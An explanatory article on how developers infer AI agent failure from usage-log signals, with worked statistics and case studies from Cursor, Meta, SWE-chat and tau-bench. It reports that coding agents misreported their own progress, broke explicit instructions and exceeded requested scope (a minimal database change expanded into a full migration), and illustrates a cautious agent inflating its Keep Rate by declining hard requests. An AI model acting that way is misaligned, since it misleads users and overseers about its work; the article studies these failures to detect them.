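# Implicit behavioral signals of AI agent failure in usage logs

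## What the signals are and how a signal can be right or wrong

An implicit signal is a user action that a product logs for other reasons and that a developer uses to infer whether the product worked. Search engines and recommender systems have long relied on such signals, especially clicks. Products built on language models get fewer clicks because people seldom follow the links in an answer, as *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) notes. Users of AI agents produce other signals, such as stopping the agent halfway, asking again, refusing an action, undoing an edit, swearing, leaving, or asking for a human. Developers study this behaviour because users rarely report failures directly and there are far too many sessions to read. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on what counts as failure.

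### Two agents and their logs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing the next call, until it finishes, gives up or needs something from the user. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or GitHub Copilot runs in a developer's terminal or editor. Suppose the developer asks it to fix a failing login test. The agent searches the code, opens some files, makes an edit, runs the test, reads the error, edits again and reports back. Before some steps, it may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse that one action.

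A turn is everything from the user's message to the agent's closing report. A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent and usually contains several turns. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) studied GitHub Copilot's logs from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 3 turns and lasted 4.2 minutes, but the mean duration was over an hour because a minority of sessions ran very long. The agent's own loop made about 87% of the calls to the language model, with no new message from the user. Logs of agent use therefore mostly record the agent's actions, with a few user actions among them.

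The usage log, or telemetry, is the record a product keeps of what its users and its agent did. It may or may not include the transcript, which is the full record of a session with its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the manual page on the logs that organisations can export from Claude Code, lists an event for each user message that gives the message's length but hides its text unless an administrator turns the text on. Other events record each tool's name, how long it ran and whether it succeeded, and whether each permission decision was an accept or a reject. Claude Code logs a reject when a user closes a permission prompt without answering. Before version 2.1.216, it also logged a reject for certain technical faults that broke the prompt, even though no user had refused anything. The number of logged rejects could therefore fall after that upgrade without any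 change in how users behaved.

A customer-service agent works in a chat window, with a narrower set of tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. When a customer's card has not arrived, the agent looks up the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if these steps don't resolve the problem. It can also hand the conversation to a human. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs, latency and errors of every tool call, with sensitive fields masked. It also surveys customers after the conversation and tracks a self-service rate, the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without a human.

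### The signals

Most of the signals in use fall into eight categories. Each has a usual interpretation and at least one explanation in which the agent did nothing wrong.

| Signal | Logged event | Usual reading | An innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The user stops the agent before its turn ends | The agent was going wrong | The user remembered a detail, or had already seen enough |
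| Retry | The user sends the same request again, reworded or not | The first answer was no good | The user wants a second version to compare |
| Undone edit | The user reverts or deletes a change the agent made | The change was wrong | The user was trying out an idea |
| Rejected change | The user declines an edit the agent proposes | The edit was bad | The user prefers to write that part by hand |
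| Refused permission | A reject decision at a permission prompt | The agent proposed something unwanted | The user closed the prompt without answering |
| Abandoned session | No further message after the agent's turn | The user gave up | The user got the answer and left |
| Frustrated language | Complaints, swearing or negative wording in a message | The user is unhappy with the agent's work | The user pasted an error log full of negative words |
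| Request for a human | A message asking for a person, or a handoff event | The agent could not help | Company policy reserves the case for a person |

Some of these signals, such as a count of interruptions, need only event data. Detecting frustrated language or reworded requests requires the message text, so a company that keeps that text out of its logs cannot use those signals.

Developers also disagree about how much each signal should count. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding dissatisfied users of an agent, gives a thumbs-down, a tool error and an abrupt end to the session a weight of 1.0, and gives signs such as rewording, repetition and negative language 0.8 or 0.5. The system multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and passes the session on for diagnosis if the highest product is at least 0.7. One full-weight signal is therefore enough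 if the system's confidence in it is at least 0.7, while a session with only 0.5 signals is never diagnosed, however many it has. An abrupt ending also seems to deserve less weight than a thumbs-down, because users also leave once they have a good answer.

### Why developers do not simply ask, or read

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report. Users rarely give it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button (0.16%), compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rewordings. That product is mainly a chat assistant, but explicit feedback is also rare for coding agents. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers for nine weeks as they used a coding agent inside Google. The developers rated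 about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%).

Users rarely rate responses because a rating doesn't help with the task at hand and giving one interrupts their work. Asking more often can lower satisfaction, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that the users who give ratings are self-selected and may be rating atypical conversations. About three quarters of the ratings in that data were positive in October 2024, but this doesn't establish that three quarters of all conversations went well.

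Large usage logs are too big for people to read in full. The Copilot data of Liu and colleagues, a sample of one week's traffic in the United States, covers 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 3.2 million users. At one minute per session, reading it would take 225,000 hours, a full working week for more than 5,600 people. The data also contains no prompts, code or model output, so researchers can use it to measure how long users pause or how often tools fail, but not to check what any user wanted.

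If a company keeps transcripts, it can have a language model, usually called a model judge, read and label them. This helps, but the judges miss a lot. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models equal numbers of answers that users had reacted to well and badly. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the well-received answers and 62% of the badly received ones. All 26 leaned towards favourable verdicts, which makes them more likely to miss failures.

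### Three things called failure

People who work with these signals use the word "failure" for three different events, and often do not say which.

One meaning of failure is that the task was not done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) correspondingly treats success as the person accomplishing what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests or committed work. Failure in this sense does not depend on the user's mood.

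Another is that the user was dissatisfied. This is a fact about the user's perception, and Nam and colleagues point out that it can part company with correctness in both directions. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Satisfaction is also hard to observe. Amplitude, a company that sells analytics software, had model judges score 27,410 sessions with its own agent in the spring of 2026. According to Goel and Hegde, in *What 27,000 AI sessions taught us about how people use agents*, 70% of the sessions got full marks for completing the task and a zero for satisfaction. The zero stands for neutral, and 97.7% of all sessions received it, because hardly anyone expressed a strong feeling either way. (These are a vendor's figures about its own product, from judges it was still calibrating.)

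The last thing a signal can mean is that the agent did something unwanted, which can happen even when the task gets done and the tests pass. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction about how to work in 38% of the episodes, misreported its own progress in 23%, and gone beyond what the developer asked for in 10%. Only 18% involved faulty code. An episode can fall into more than one category. In one case, the developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Misreported progress is especially hard to detect from user behaviour, since a user who believes a false report has no reason to react. The study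 counts only what developers objected to in the conversation, so its percentages may be a poor guide to failures in general.

A signal can track one of these meanings and be nearly useless for the others. A refused permission is evidence about whether the agent proposed something unwanted, but it is little evidence of whether the task got done. Swearing is evidence about the user's mood. When users ask for a human, the meanings can conflict. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise its satisfaction score by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people, but that this lowers its self-service rate. In some products, the agent's job is to hand users off. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) presents an agent that questions bank customers and routes them, so a transfer to the right person is a success, and a developer who counted transfers as failures would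 mislabel it.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Once a developer has defined failure, three numbers measure how well a signal tracks it. For example, a signal might fire in 30 of 100 failed sessions and 45 of 900 successful ones.

| | Signal fires | Signal does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that failed (here, 10%). Precision is the share of flagged sessions that failed (30 out of 75, or 40%). Recall is the share of failed sessions that the signal flagged (30 out of 100, or 30%).

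This signal is decent for choosing which sessions to read, because a flagged session is four times as likely to be a failure as one picked at random. It is poor for finding every failure, because it misses 70 of the 100. The absence of a flag is also only weak evidence that a session succeeded, since 70 of the 925 unflagged sessions failed, or about 7.6%, compared with 10% overall.

Precision also moves with the base rate, even when users behave in the same way. Write r for recall, f for the share of successes in which the signal fires (45 out of 900, or 5%) and b for the base rate. Then

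precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose the agent improves until only 2% of sessions fail, with r and f unchanged. In 1,000 sessions, the signal now fires in 6 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 successes, so precision drops from 40% to 11%. A precision figure measured on one product or model may therefore not hold for a different product or a newer model.

The signal's raw rate is also misleading. In the original example, the signal fires in 7.5% of sessions. If the agent's failure rate halves from 10% to 5%, the signal's rate falls only to 6.25%, because most of the firings were false alarms. A team watching this rate could easily miss the improvement.

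Precision is the easiest of the three numbers to measure, because a reviewer only has to read flagged sessions. Measuring recall also requires checking a sample of unflagged sessions for failures the signals missed.

### The SWE-chat dataset

Much of the public evidence on coding agents comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions from open-source developers. The developers had installed Entire.io, a free tool that records sessions with a coding agent and links them to commits, the saved versions of a project's code. As of September 2026, the collection holds almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 public code repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code. Unlike the Copilot data, it includes transcripts, and it shows which committed lines were written by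 the agent and which by the human. Researchers can therefore compare what a user said about the agent's work with what later happened to that work.

The dataset has serious limits as a sample. Its users are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and none of the code is private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The worst gap is in failed sessions. Session logs enter the dataset along with a commit, so a session may be missing if the user threw away everything the agent did.

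SWE-chat is also growing fast enough to change the results drawn from it. The April 2026 release covered 205 repositories, and 85% of its sessions came from Claude Code. Between that release and the September one, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44% to 59%. Better agents and a different mix of contributors may each explain part of the increase, so a figure from SWE-chat is hard to interpret without knowing which release it came from.

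Many of its labels come from model judges, including pushback, which is a message after the agent's turn that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Labeling pushback is expensive because the judge must be given the whole session up to that point, so Baumann and colleagues used a small model. It agreed with human annotators on whether there was pushback in 79 of 100 prompts, and on which kind in 67 of 100. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from the earlier release and the rest from another source, so part of the agreement between the two studies comes from counting the same sessions twice.

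## The case for judging agents by what their users do

Some developers treat user behaviour as a direct measure of an agent's quality and use it to decide whether a change improved the agent. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this.

Behavioral data is more plentiful than ratings because every session leaves some record of what the user did, even when the user rates nothing. Collecting that record also takes none of the user's time. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) made this point about search engines and added that asking for explicit feedback can change how people use the product.

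Users' behaviour also comes from real tasks. The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmark tasks are tidier than what users type. According to *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, Cursor's engineers noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, and built a private benchmark, CursorBench, with vaguer tasks. One is a pasted error trace and the word "fix". Even so, Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness*, an account of Cursor's methods in 2026, that the best benchmarks "only approximate real usage". The blogger rohitmalh adds in *Proof in Production* that a benchmark usually scores one aspect of quality, such as correctness, while engineers also care about speed, readability and ease of maintenance.

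Supporters of this approach can accept that every signal has innocent explanations and still use the signals to compare versions of an agent. In an A/B test, a developer assigns users at random to two versions. Users who stop the agent because they remembered a detail, or who leave because they got their answer, should appear about equally often in both groups. If a signal's rate differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the versions must have caused the difference.

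### Clicks in web search

Research on web search had shown that users' behaviour is better evidence for comparing results than for judging a single result on its own. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked 34 students to answer ten questions with Google while an eye tracker recorded which results they looked at. Five other people judged how promising each result looked. In a second phase, 22 more students did the same task, but for some of them the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list.

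Clicks were a poor guide to whether a result was good, partly because students trusted Google's order. In the swapped lists, when the judges preferred the second result and the student clicked only one of the top two, the student chose the first result 10 times and the second 7 times. The meaning of a click also depended on the rest of the page. Students who saw reversed lists clicked on less relevant results, with an average place of 3.27 in the judges' ranking, compared with 2.67 for the other students (1 is best).

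Comparisons between results worked much better. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, Joachims and colleagues inferred only that the student preferred the third to the second. These inferred preferences matched the judges' 80.8% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. A follow-up, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations in Web search*, found that such preferences also hold between results from different queries when a user rewords a search several times.

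The reversed list was also a small A/B test with a known answer, since the researchers had made one version worse on purpose. Students given the reversed list clicked less often (0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80) and further down the page (an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66).

Fox and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour as a sign of whether searchers were satisfied. Joachims and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as showing that the total time a person spends with a search engine and the number of clicks indicate satisfaction. They also cite a study by Kelly and Belkin in which reading time was a poor indicator of whether a document was relevant, because it varied between people and tasks. A random split deals with this kind of variation because both groups then contain similar mixes of people and tasks.

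A search page shows ten results at once, so one user's clicks can reveal a preference. Because an agent normally gives one answer, the comparison has to be between groups of users, which takes many more sessions.

### How a weak signal can rank two versions

The signal from the earlier worked example, which fires in 30% of failed sessions (r) and 5% of successful ones (f), is too weak to show whether a single session failed.

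Now suppose that version A of an agent fails in 10% of sessions and version B in 8%. If b is the base rate of failure, the share of sessions in which the signal fires is

signal rate = f + b(r − f).

That gives 7.5% for version A and 7.0% for version B. The gap between them is

(r − f)(b_A − b_B) = 0.25 × 2 points = 0.5 points.

The signal ranks the versions correctly as long as it fires more often in failures than in successes and the test is large enough for the gap between versions to stand out from chance. With 1,000 sessions per version, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 1.2 percentage points, so a real gap of half a point can't be told apart from chance. With 100,000 sessions per version, the standard error is about 0.12 points, and the same gap is about four times as large. A big product can easily supply that many, since the 200,000 sessions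 needed for two versions are about 1.5% of the one-week sample of Copilot traffic that Liu and colleagues studied. These calculations treat sessions as independent, but one user's sessions tend to resemble each other, so a real test needs more.

The signal captures only a quarter of the true improvement, so a tiny change in a behavioural measure can reflect a larger change in quality. Unless a test is very large, finding no difference is weak evidence that quality stayed the same.

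All of this depends on r and f being the same for both versions. Random assignment makes the two groups of users and their tasks similar, but it doesn't ensure that users react the same way to agents that behave differently. Suppose version B still fails less often, in 8% of sessions, but something about its style raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%. Its signal rate is then 7.9%, higher than version A's 7.5%, so the better version looks worse. More data would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

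### How Cursor tests a change

Most of the changes Heule and Katz describe are to the harness, the software that gives the language model its instructions, tools and background information. An engineer starts with an idea, such as a new search tool or a different way to summarise long conversations. CursorBench gives a quick measure of quality without involving users. Cursor then deploys two or more variants of the harness and splits real usage between them.

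Some of Cursor's measurements are simple, such as response time, the amount of text the model processes and the number of tool calls. Heule and Katz say these are useful but aren't enough to tell whether the agent did a good job. Cursor uses two behavioural measures to judge that.

The first is the Keep Rate, the fraction of a given set of agent-proposed code changes that remains in the user's codebase after a fixed interval. Cursor measures it at several intervals, though Heule and Katz do not give their lengths. The reasoning is that when the agent's first attempt is poor, users rewrite it by hand or ask the agent to fix it, so less of the original code remains. Users also change good code for other reasons. This matters a great deal when judging a single edit, but much less when comparing two groups in which those reasons are equally common.

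For the other measure, a language model reads the user's response to the agent's initial output and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz regard a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent did its job, and a user pasting in a stack trace (the listing a program prints when it crashes) as reliable evidence that it did not. This measure can cover sessions that have no Keep Rate because the agent explained something without writing code, but it requires the user to write back.

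Finally, the team keeps the change or drops it. Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising conversations and dropped it after seeing a negligible difference in agent quality. The test may have missed a modest benefit, since a weak signal makes differences look smaller. Dropping the model was still sensible, because the extra cost was certain and any benefit was too small to see.

### What two live tests found

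Cursor's best-known test of this kind concerned semantic search, which lets an agent look for code by meaning. An agent without it relies on tools such as grep, which match exact text or patterns. These tools can miss the relevant files if a developer asks where an application handles authentication and the files never use that word. Cursor announced the results on 6 November 2025. According to *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025), a summary of the test by the machine-learning software company ZenML, both groups of users had the same underlying model, but only one group's agent had semantic search.

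| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer accuracy on Cursor's own benchmark | 12.5% higher with semantic search, averaged across models |
| Code retention, all codebases | 0.3% higher with semantic search |
| Code retention, codebases of 1,000 files or more | 2.6% higher with semantic search |
| Dissatisfied follow-up requests | 2.2% more without semantic search |

The benchmark gain is about forty times the overall gain in retention, though the ratio means little in itself because the two measure different things. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark questions all require finding something in a codebase, while the live test covered every request, including many that needed no search. AI Engineer (2026), in notes on a conference talk about the work, points out that an average over all requests can hide larger gains on the ones that need the tool. The bigger effect in large codebases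 fits this explanation, since those are the hardest to search by exact text. A team with only the benchmark would have had little idea how much the tool mattered in everyday use.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. As ZenML notes, Cursor did not give the length of the test, the number of users or the statistical significance of the results. A 0.3% difference could be reliable if the test covered millions of edits, or it could be noise. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GitHub's own agent, with a comparable tool cutting the time per task by 2% and no change in quality. The announcement does not explain how GitHub measured quality, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Cursor's result.

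A test at Meta is better documented. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a coding agent as it works. Every few steps, a language model reads the transcript so far and checks for problems, such as the agent ignoring instructions, repeating itself or calling tools wrongly. If it finds any, it inserts a note telling the agent how to get back on course. For 15 days, Meta turned Wink on for half of the live traffic of its internal coding agent.

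Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session with Wink on. If Wink had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). The agent processed 5.3% less text per session, and its rate of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Running time fell by 4.3%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.073).

Nanda and colleagues also used a model to judge whether agents recovered after Wink intervened. It rated the agent as recovered in 91% of conversations with a single intervention. Recovery meant only that the agent made progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the mistake, and some of those agents might have recovered anyway. The live test, which found a 4.2% drop in the need for human help, better shows how much Wink helped engineers because it had a control group and covered all sessions, including those where nothing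 went wrong.

The design also helped keep the signal's errors similar in the two groups. Users could not see Wink's notes, so nobody could become more patient or watchful from reading one.

### When the errors differ

Wink did not meet the condition perfectly. When the agent had strayed from its instructions, a note sometimes led it to end its turn and ask the user a question. Nanda and colleagues consider these stops justified, but the user's replies add messages to the log. If the count of engineer interventions included any of these replies, the test understated Wink's benefit. Any change that makes an agent ask more questions could have the same problem, and a team that looks only at how often users step in might reject a more careful agent.

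The Keep Rate has a similar weakness in the opposite direction, because a cautious agent can raise it by writing less. Suppose users make 100 requests, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each calls for 100 lines of code. Version A attempts them all, while Version B writes the same code for the easy requests but declines the hard ones.

| | Lines proposed | Lines kept | Keep Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, easy requests | 6,000 | 5,100 | 85% |
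| Version A, hard requests | 4,000 | 1,900 | 47.5% |
| Version A, all requests | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| Version B, all requests | 6,000 | 5,100 | 85% |

Version B's Keep Rate is 15 points higher, although it is no better at any request and gives users 1,900 fewer lines of code that they would have kept. Random assignment gave both versions the same requests, but each version's behavior then determined which requests counted towards its Keep Rate.

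Real products change in this way. In September 2025, Cursor announced a new version of Tab, its model for suggesting code as the user types, that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the old version made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303 (taking the 28% as a relative increase). Users would get about as many useful suggestions as before and see about 210 fewer unwanted ones. That is a real improvement, but the higher accept rate could be misread as a 28% increase in useful suggestions.

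Dividing by something the agent cannot influence, such as the number of users assigned to each version, partly solves this. Lines kept per assigned user would show the problem with version B. But that measure favours an agent that writes 200 lines where 50 would do, so it works best alongside the Keep Rate. A more direct check is to have people label a random sample of sessions from each version and compare how often the signal is wrong.

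## The case for using signals only to choose which sessions to review

On a more modest view, developers should use signals only to choose which sessions to read. If a user rewords the same request three times, a developer should read the session before deciding whether the agent failed. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, whereas counting it in a quality score would make the agent look worse than it is.

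*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's guide, separates triage, which ranks cases for investigation, from a verdict, which identifies the action that caused a failure. A method can be accurate enough for triage but too unreliable for verdicts. The guide cites a study of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which the best automated method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A reworded request contains much less information than those logs, so it is an even weaker basis for a verdict.

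Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) develop this view in detail and test it in *Signals*. They don't treat signals as quality scores because the same behaviour can be good or bad depending on context. For example, a terse answer may suit an expert but frustrate a novice.

### Three groups of signals

Chen and colleagues sort signals into three groups, according to whether they come from the conversation, the agent's actions or the surrounding systems.

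| Group | Pattern | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Misalignment | The user corrects the agent, rewords a request or asks what it meant |
| Interaction | Stagnation | The agent gives nearly the same reply again, or the conversation drags on |
| Interaction | Disengagement | The user asks for a human, complains strongly or quits |
| Interaction | Satisfaction | The user says thanks or confirms that something worked |
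| Execution | Failure | A tool call returns nothing useful, perhaps because the agent left out a required field |
| Execution | Loop | The agent keeps repeating a call or cycling between tools |
| Environment | Exhaustion | A service goes down, or the session hits a usage limit |

Only some of these signals are user behaviour. The execution signals come from the agent's own tool calls, so they can appear even when the user never reacts.

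Simple rules detect all of these signals without calling a language model. A program searches the user's messages for listed phrases, such as a request for a human, and allows for typos. Users can reword a request without using any listed phrase, so the program also compares nearby messages and flags those with similar wording. A similar check finds near-duplicates among the agent's replies.

To detect loops, the program looks for patterns in the sequence of tool calls. According to Plano's *Signals*, the documentation for the team's own software, the software flags an agent that calls the same tool at least three times, with identical or varied inputs, or alternates between tools for at least three cycles. An agent that correctly looks up three orders for one customer would meet the threshold for varied inputs. That does little harm if the flag only sends the session to a reader, who can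 see at once that the agent did nothing wrong.

Chen and colleagues use environment signals to diagnose system problems but keep them out of training data, because an outage is not evidence of a bad decision by the agent. If an agent calls the correct refund tool while the refund service is down, a model trained on that session as a bad example might learn to avoid the tool. Environment faults are sometimes hard to separate from agent mistakes. Chen and colleagues class a full context window (the limit on how much text a model can process at once) as an environment fault, but an agent can fill its own window by fetching useless records.

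### The test on tau-bench

The test used tau-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent has to help the customer using its tools while following company policy. A session passes if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent has given the customer any required information.

Chen and colleagues drew three samples of 100 sessions each from a public collection of sessions produced by several agents. They picked the first sample at random and the second from sessions with at least ten user messages, a simple filter a developer might try first. For the third, they used a combined score that favoured sessions with interaction or execution signals.

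Three annotators read all 300 sessions in shuffled order, without knowing how each had been chosen. They marked a session as informative if it gave a developer enough concrete evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, and the majority vote determined the session's label.

By this standard, 82% of the sessions chosen by signals were informative, compared with 74% of those chosen by the length filter and 54% of those chosen at random. A reviewer would read an average of 1.22 sessions to find an informative one using signals, 1.35 using the length filter and 1.85 using random choice. The advantage of signals over random choice is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their advantage over the length filter could be due to chance (p = 0.232).

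The annotators often disagreed about what was informative. Chen and colleagues report an agreement of 0.477 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance:

AC1 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = 2π(1 − π).

Here p_a is the share of annotator pairs that agreed, π is the average share of "yes" votes, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators voted yes about 67% of the time, which makes p_e about 0.44. An AC1 of 0.477 then means two annotators agreed on about 71% of sessions. The annotators were unanimous on 130 of the 210 sessions that the majority called informative.

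Chen and colleagues call this agreement "moderate", a label from a scale devised for an older statistic called kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that this scale is inappropriate for AC1. Kappa for the same votes would be about 0.34, which is only "fair" on that scale.

Because the annotators did not know how each session had been chosen, their disagreements probably hid differences between the samples more than they created them. The overlap between the selection rules and the annotators' question is a bigger worry. The rules favour sessions with visible complaints and repeated tool calls, and the annotators were looking for visible evidence of something to improve.

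### Informative sessions and failed sessions

The results look quite different if the goal is to find failures. These counts follow from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report:

| Sample of 100 sessions | Failed | Failed and informative | Passed | Passed and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 28 | 63 | 26 |
| Ten or more user messages | 70 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
| Signals | 52 | 50 | 48 | 32 |

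A team that mainly wanted to read failures would have done better to pick long conversations than to use the signals. Selecting by length yielded 70 failures and selecting by signals yielded 52, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01). Selecting by length also yielded more informative failures. The signals yielded more informative sessions overall only because 32 of the passing sessions they selected were informative, compared with 15 for length.

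Chen and colleagues also estimated what share of each method's sample would be informative if every sample had the same mix of passes and failures as the random one. The shares were 77.6% for signals, 62.7% for length and 54% for random choice. This suggests that signals are better at picking informative sessions among those with the same outcome, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcomes would still get the counts in the table.

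Successful sessions can be worth reading because an agent in tau-bench can break a policy or waste many tool calls and still leave the database in the right state. Coding agents can also pass the tests after a poor process, which *AgentLens* (2026) calls a "lucky pass". According to *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), 10.7% of the passing runs in that study had problems such as blind retries or missing checks.

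A developer might also want to read successful sessions to find good work for the agent to imitate, and Chen and colleagues included satisfaction signals for this purpose. The test gives little support for that use. Annotators marked only 2 of the 82 informative sessions in the signal sample as examples of success, so at least 30 of the 32 informative passes were informative for another reason, usually a flaw.

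In the random sample, 9 of the 37 failed sessions did not give the annotators enough evidence to suggest an improvement. A developer who needs to know how often the agent fails must still count these sessions.

The failure counts above measure how often sessions missed tau-bench's standard, which is only a rough guide to how often a real customer would have been let down. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks. Of the sessions that tau-bench marked as failed, the participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have been happy with a result that broke company policy, but tau-bench can also reject a valid way of solving the problem. It can be too lenient as well. *Establishing Best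 Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because leaving the database alone is sometimes correct.

### What simulated customers leave open

Simulated customers are a particular problem when testing signals, because many signals depend on how people express annoyance. Zhou and colleagues compared people with models playing the same customers. They found that 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. The models also tended to change approach politely where a person might call the agent ridiculous. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on the retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

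This could make signals look worse or better in the test than they are in practice. Real customers complain more openly, which gives the rules more to detect. But their short messages may contain none of the listed phrases, and Plano's phrase lists are mainly designed for English.

The test also covered only the combined score, which mixes user behaviour with the agent's tool calls, so it doesn't show whether complaints or rewordings would be useful on their own.

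### How a flag turns into a score

Signals meant for choosing which sessions to review can easily end up being used to score them. Plano's software implements the signals from the paper and combines them into a quality score from 0 to 100. Each session starts at 50, gains points for satisfaction and loses them for complaints, loops and environment faults. An outage can therefore lower an agent's quality score, even though the paper uses environment signals only for diagnosis. The documentation suggests alerts for sessions that score "severe", but also states that the signals don't capture whether the agent completed the task.

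A flag is easier to use properly when the reviewer can see what triggered it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. The agents often corrected a wrong value without calling the calculator again. Under a rule based on repeated calls, they were then labeled as not having checked the result, although they had recovered from the error. This rule's labels agreed poorly with human review (kappa = 0.29), and Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing the supporting evidence with every label. Plano's flags include the position of the message that triggered them and, where available, the matching words.

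### Whether review can keep up

Developers who use signals to compare versions can reply, with good reason, that reading sessions is too slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists checked errors that a language model had already flagged in tau-bench sessions. Each session took about 20 minutes, so 100 would take about 33 hours.

Comparing two versions requires reviewing far more than 100 sessions. In the earlier example, version A failed in 10% of sessions and version B in 8%. Reviewers would have to read about 1,600 random sessions from each version for that gap to be twice the size of a typical chance difference. At 20 minutes per session, that would take more than 1,000 hours, which is too much to repeat for every daily change. Using signals to choose the sessions wouldn't reduce this work, because the sample would be unrepresentative. In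 the tau-bench test, 52% of the sessions chosen using signals had failed, compared with 37% of the random ones.

The reply shows that signals can also be used to compare versions, at least for products with enough traffic for A/B tests. Signals are still useful for choosing sessions to review, because a comparison between versions rarely explains what went wrong. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents describes the same trade-off. Reading transcripts catches subtle problems but "doesn't scale", while A/B tests scale but give less evidence about why something changed.

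Another challenge to this approach is that models can judge sessions cheaply. Chen and colleagues use simple rules because they consider having a model read every session too expensive. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened each transcript and had a model judge it in a single call. Judging 73 failed sessions cost $0.11 to $1.33 in total, depending on the model. At those rates, judging 10,000 similar sessions a day would cost about $15 to $180 daily.

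The judges also found more failures than simple rules did. Of 29 failed tau-bench retail sessions, the four models each flagged between 21 and 26, while rules that checked only tool outputs flagged 9. Those rules are similar, but not identical, to the execution signals. Because every session in the test had failed, a judge that flagged everything would have got a perfect score, and the results don't show how many successful sessions the judges would have sent to a reviewer.

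A model judge can also select sessions for review, leaving a person to decide what went wrong. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) warn that a model used this way is biased toward problems it can already detect, and they advise including some random sessions in every batch. Phrase lists and loop rules have the same bias.

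## The case for checking the work itself: failures users do not react to

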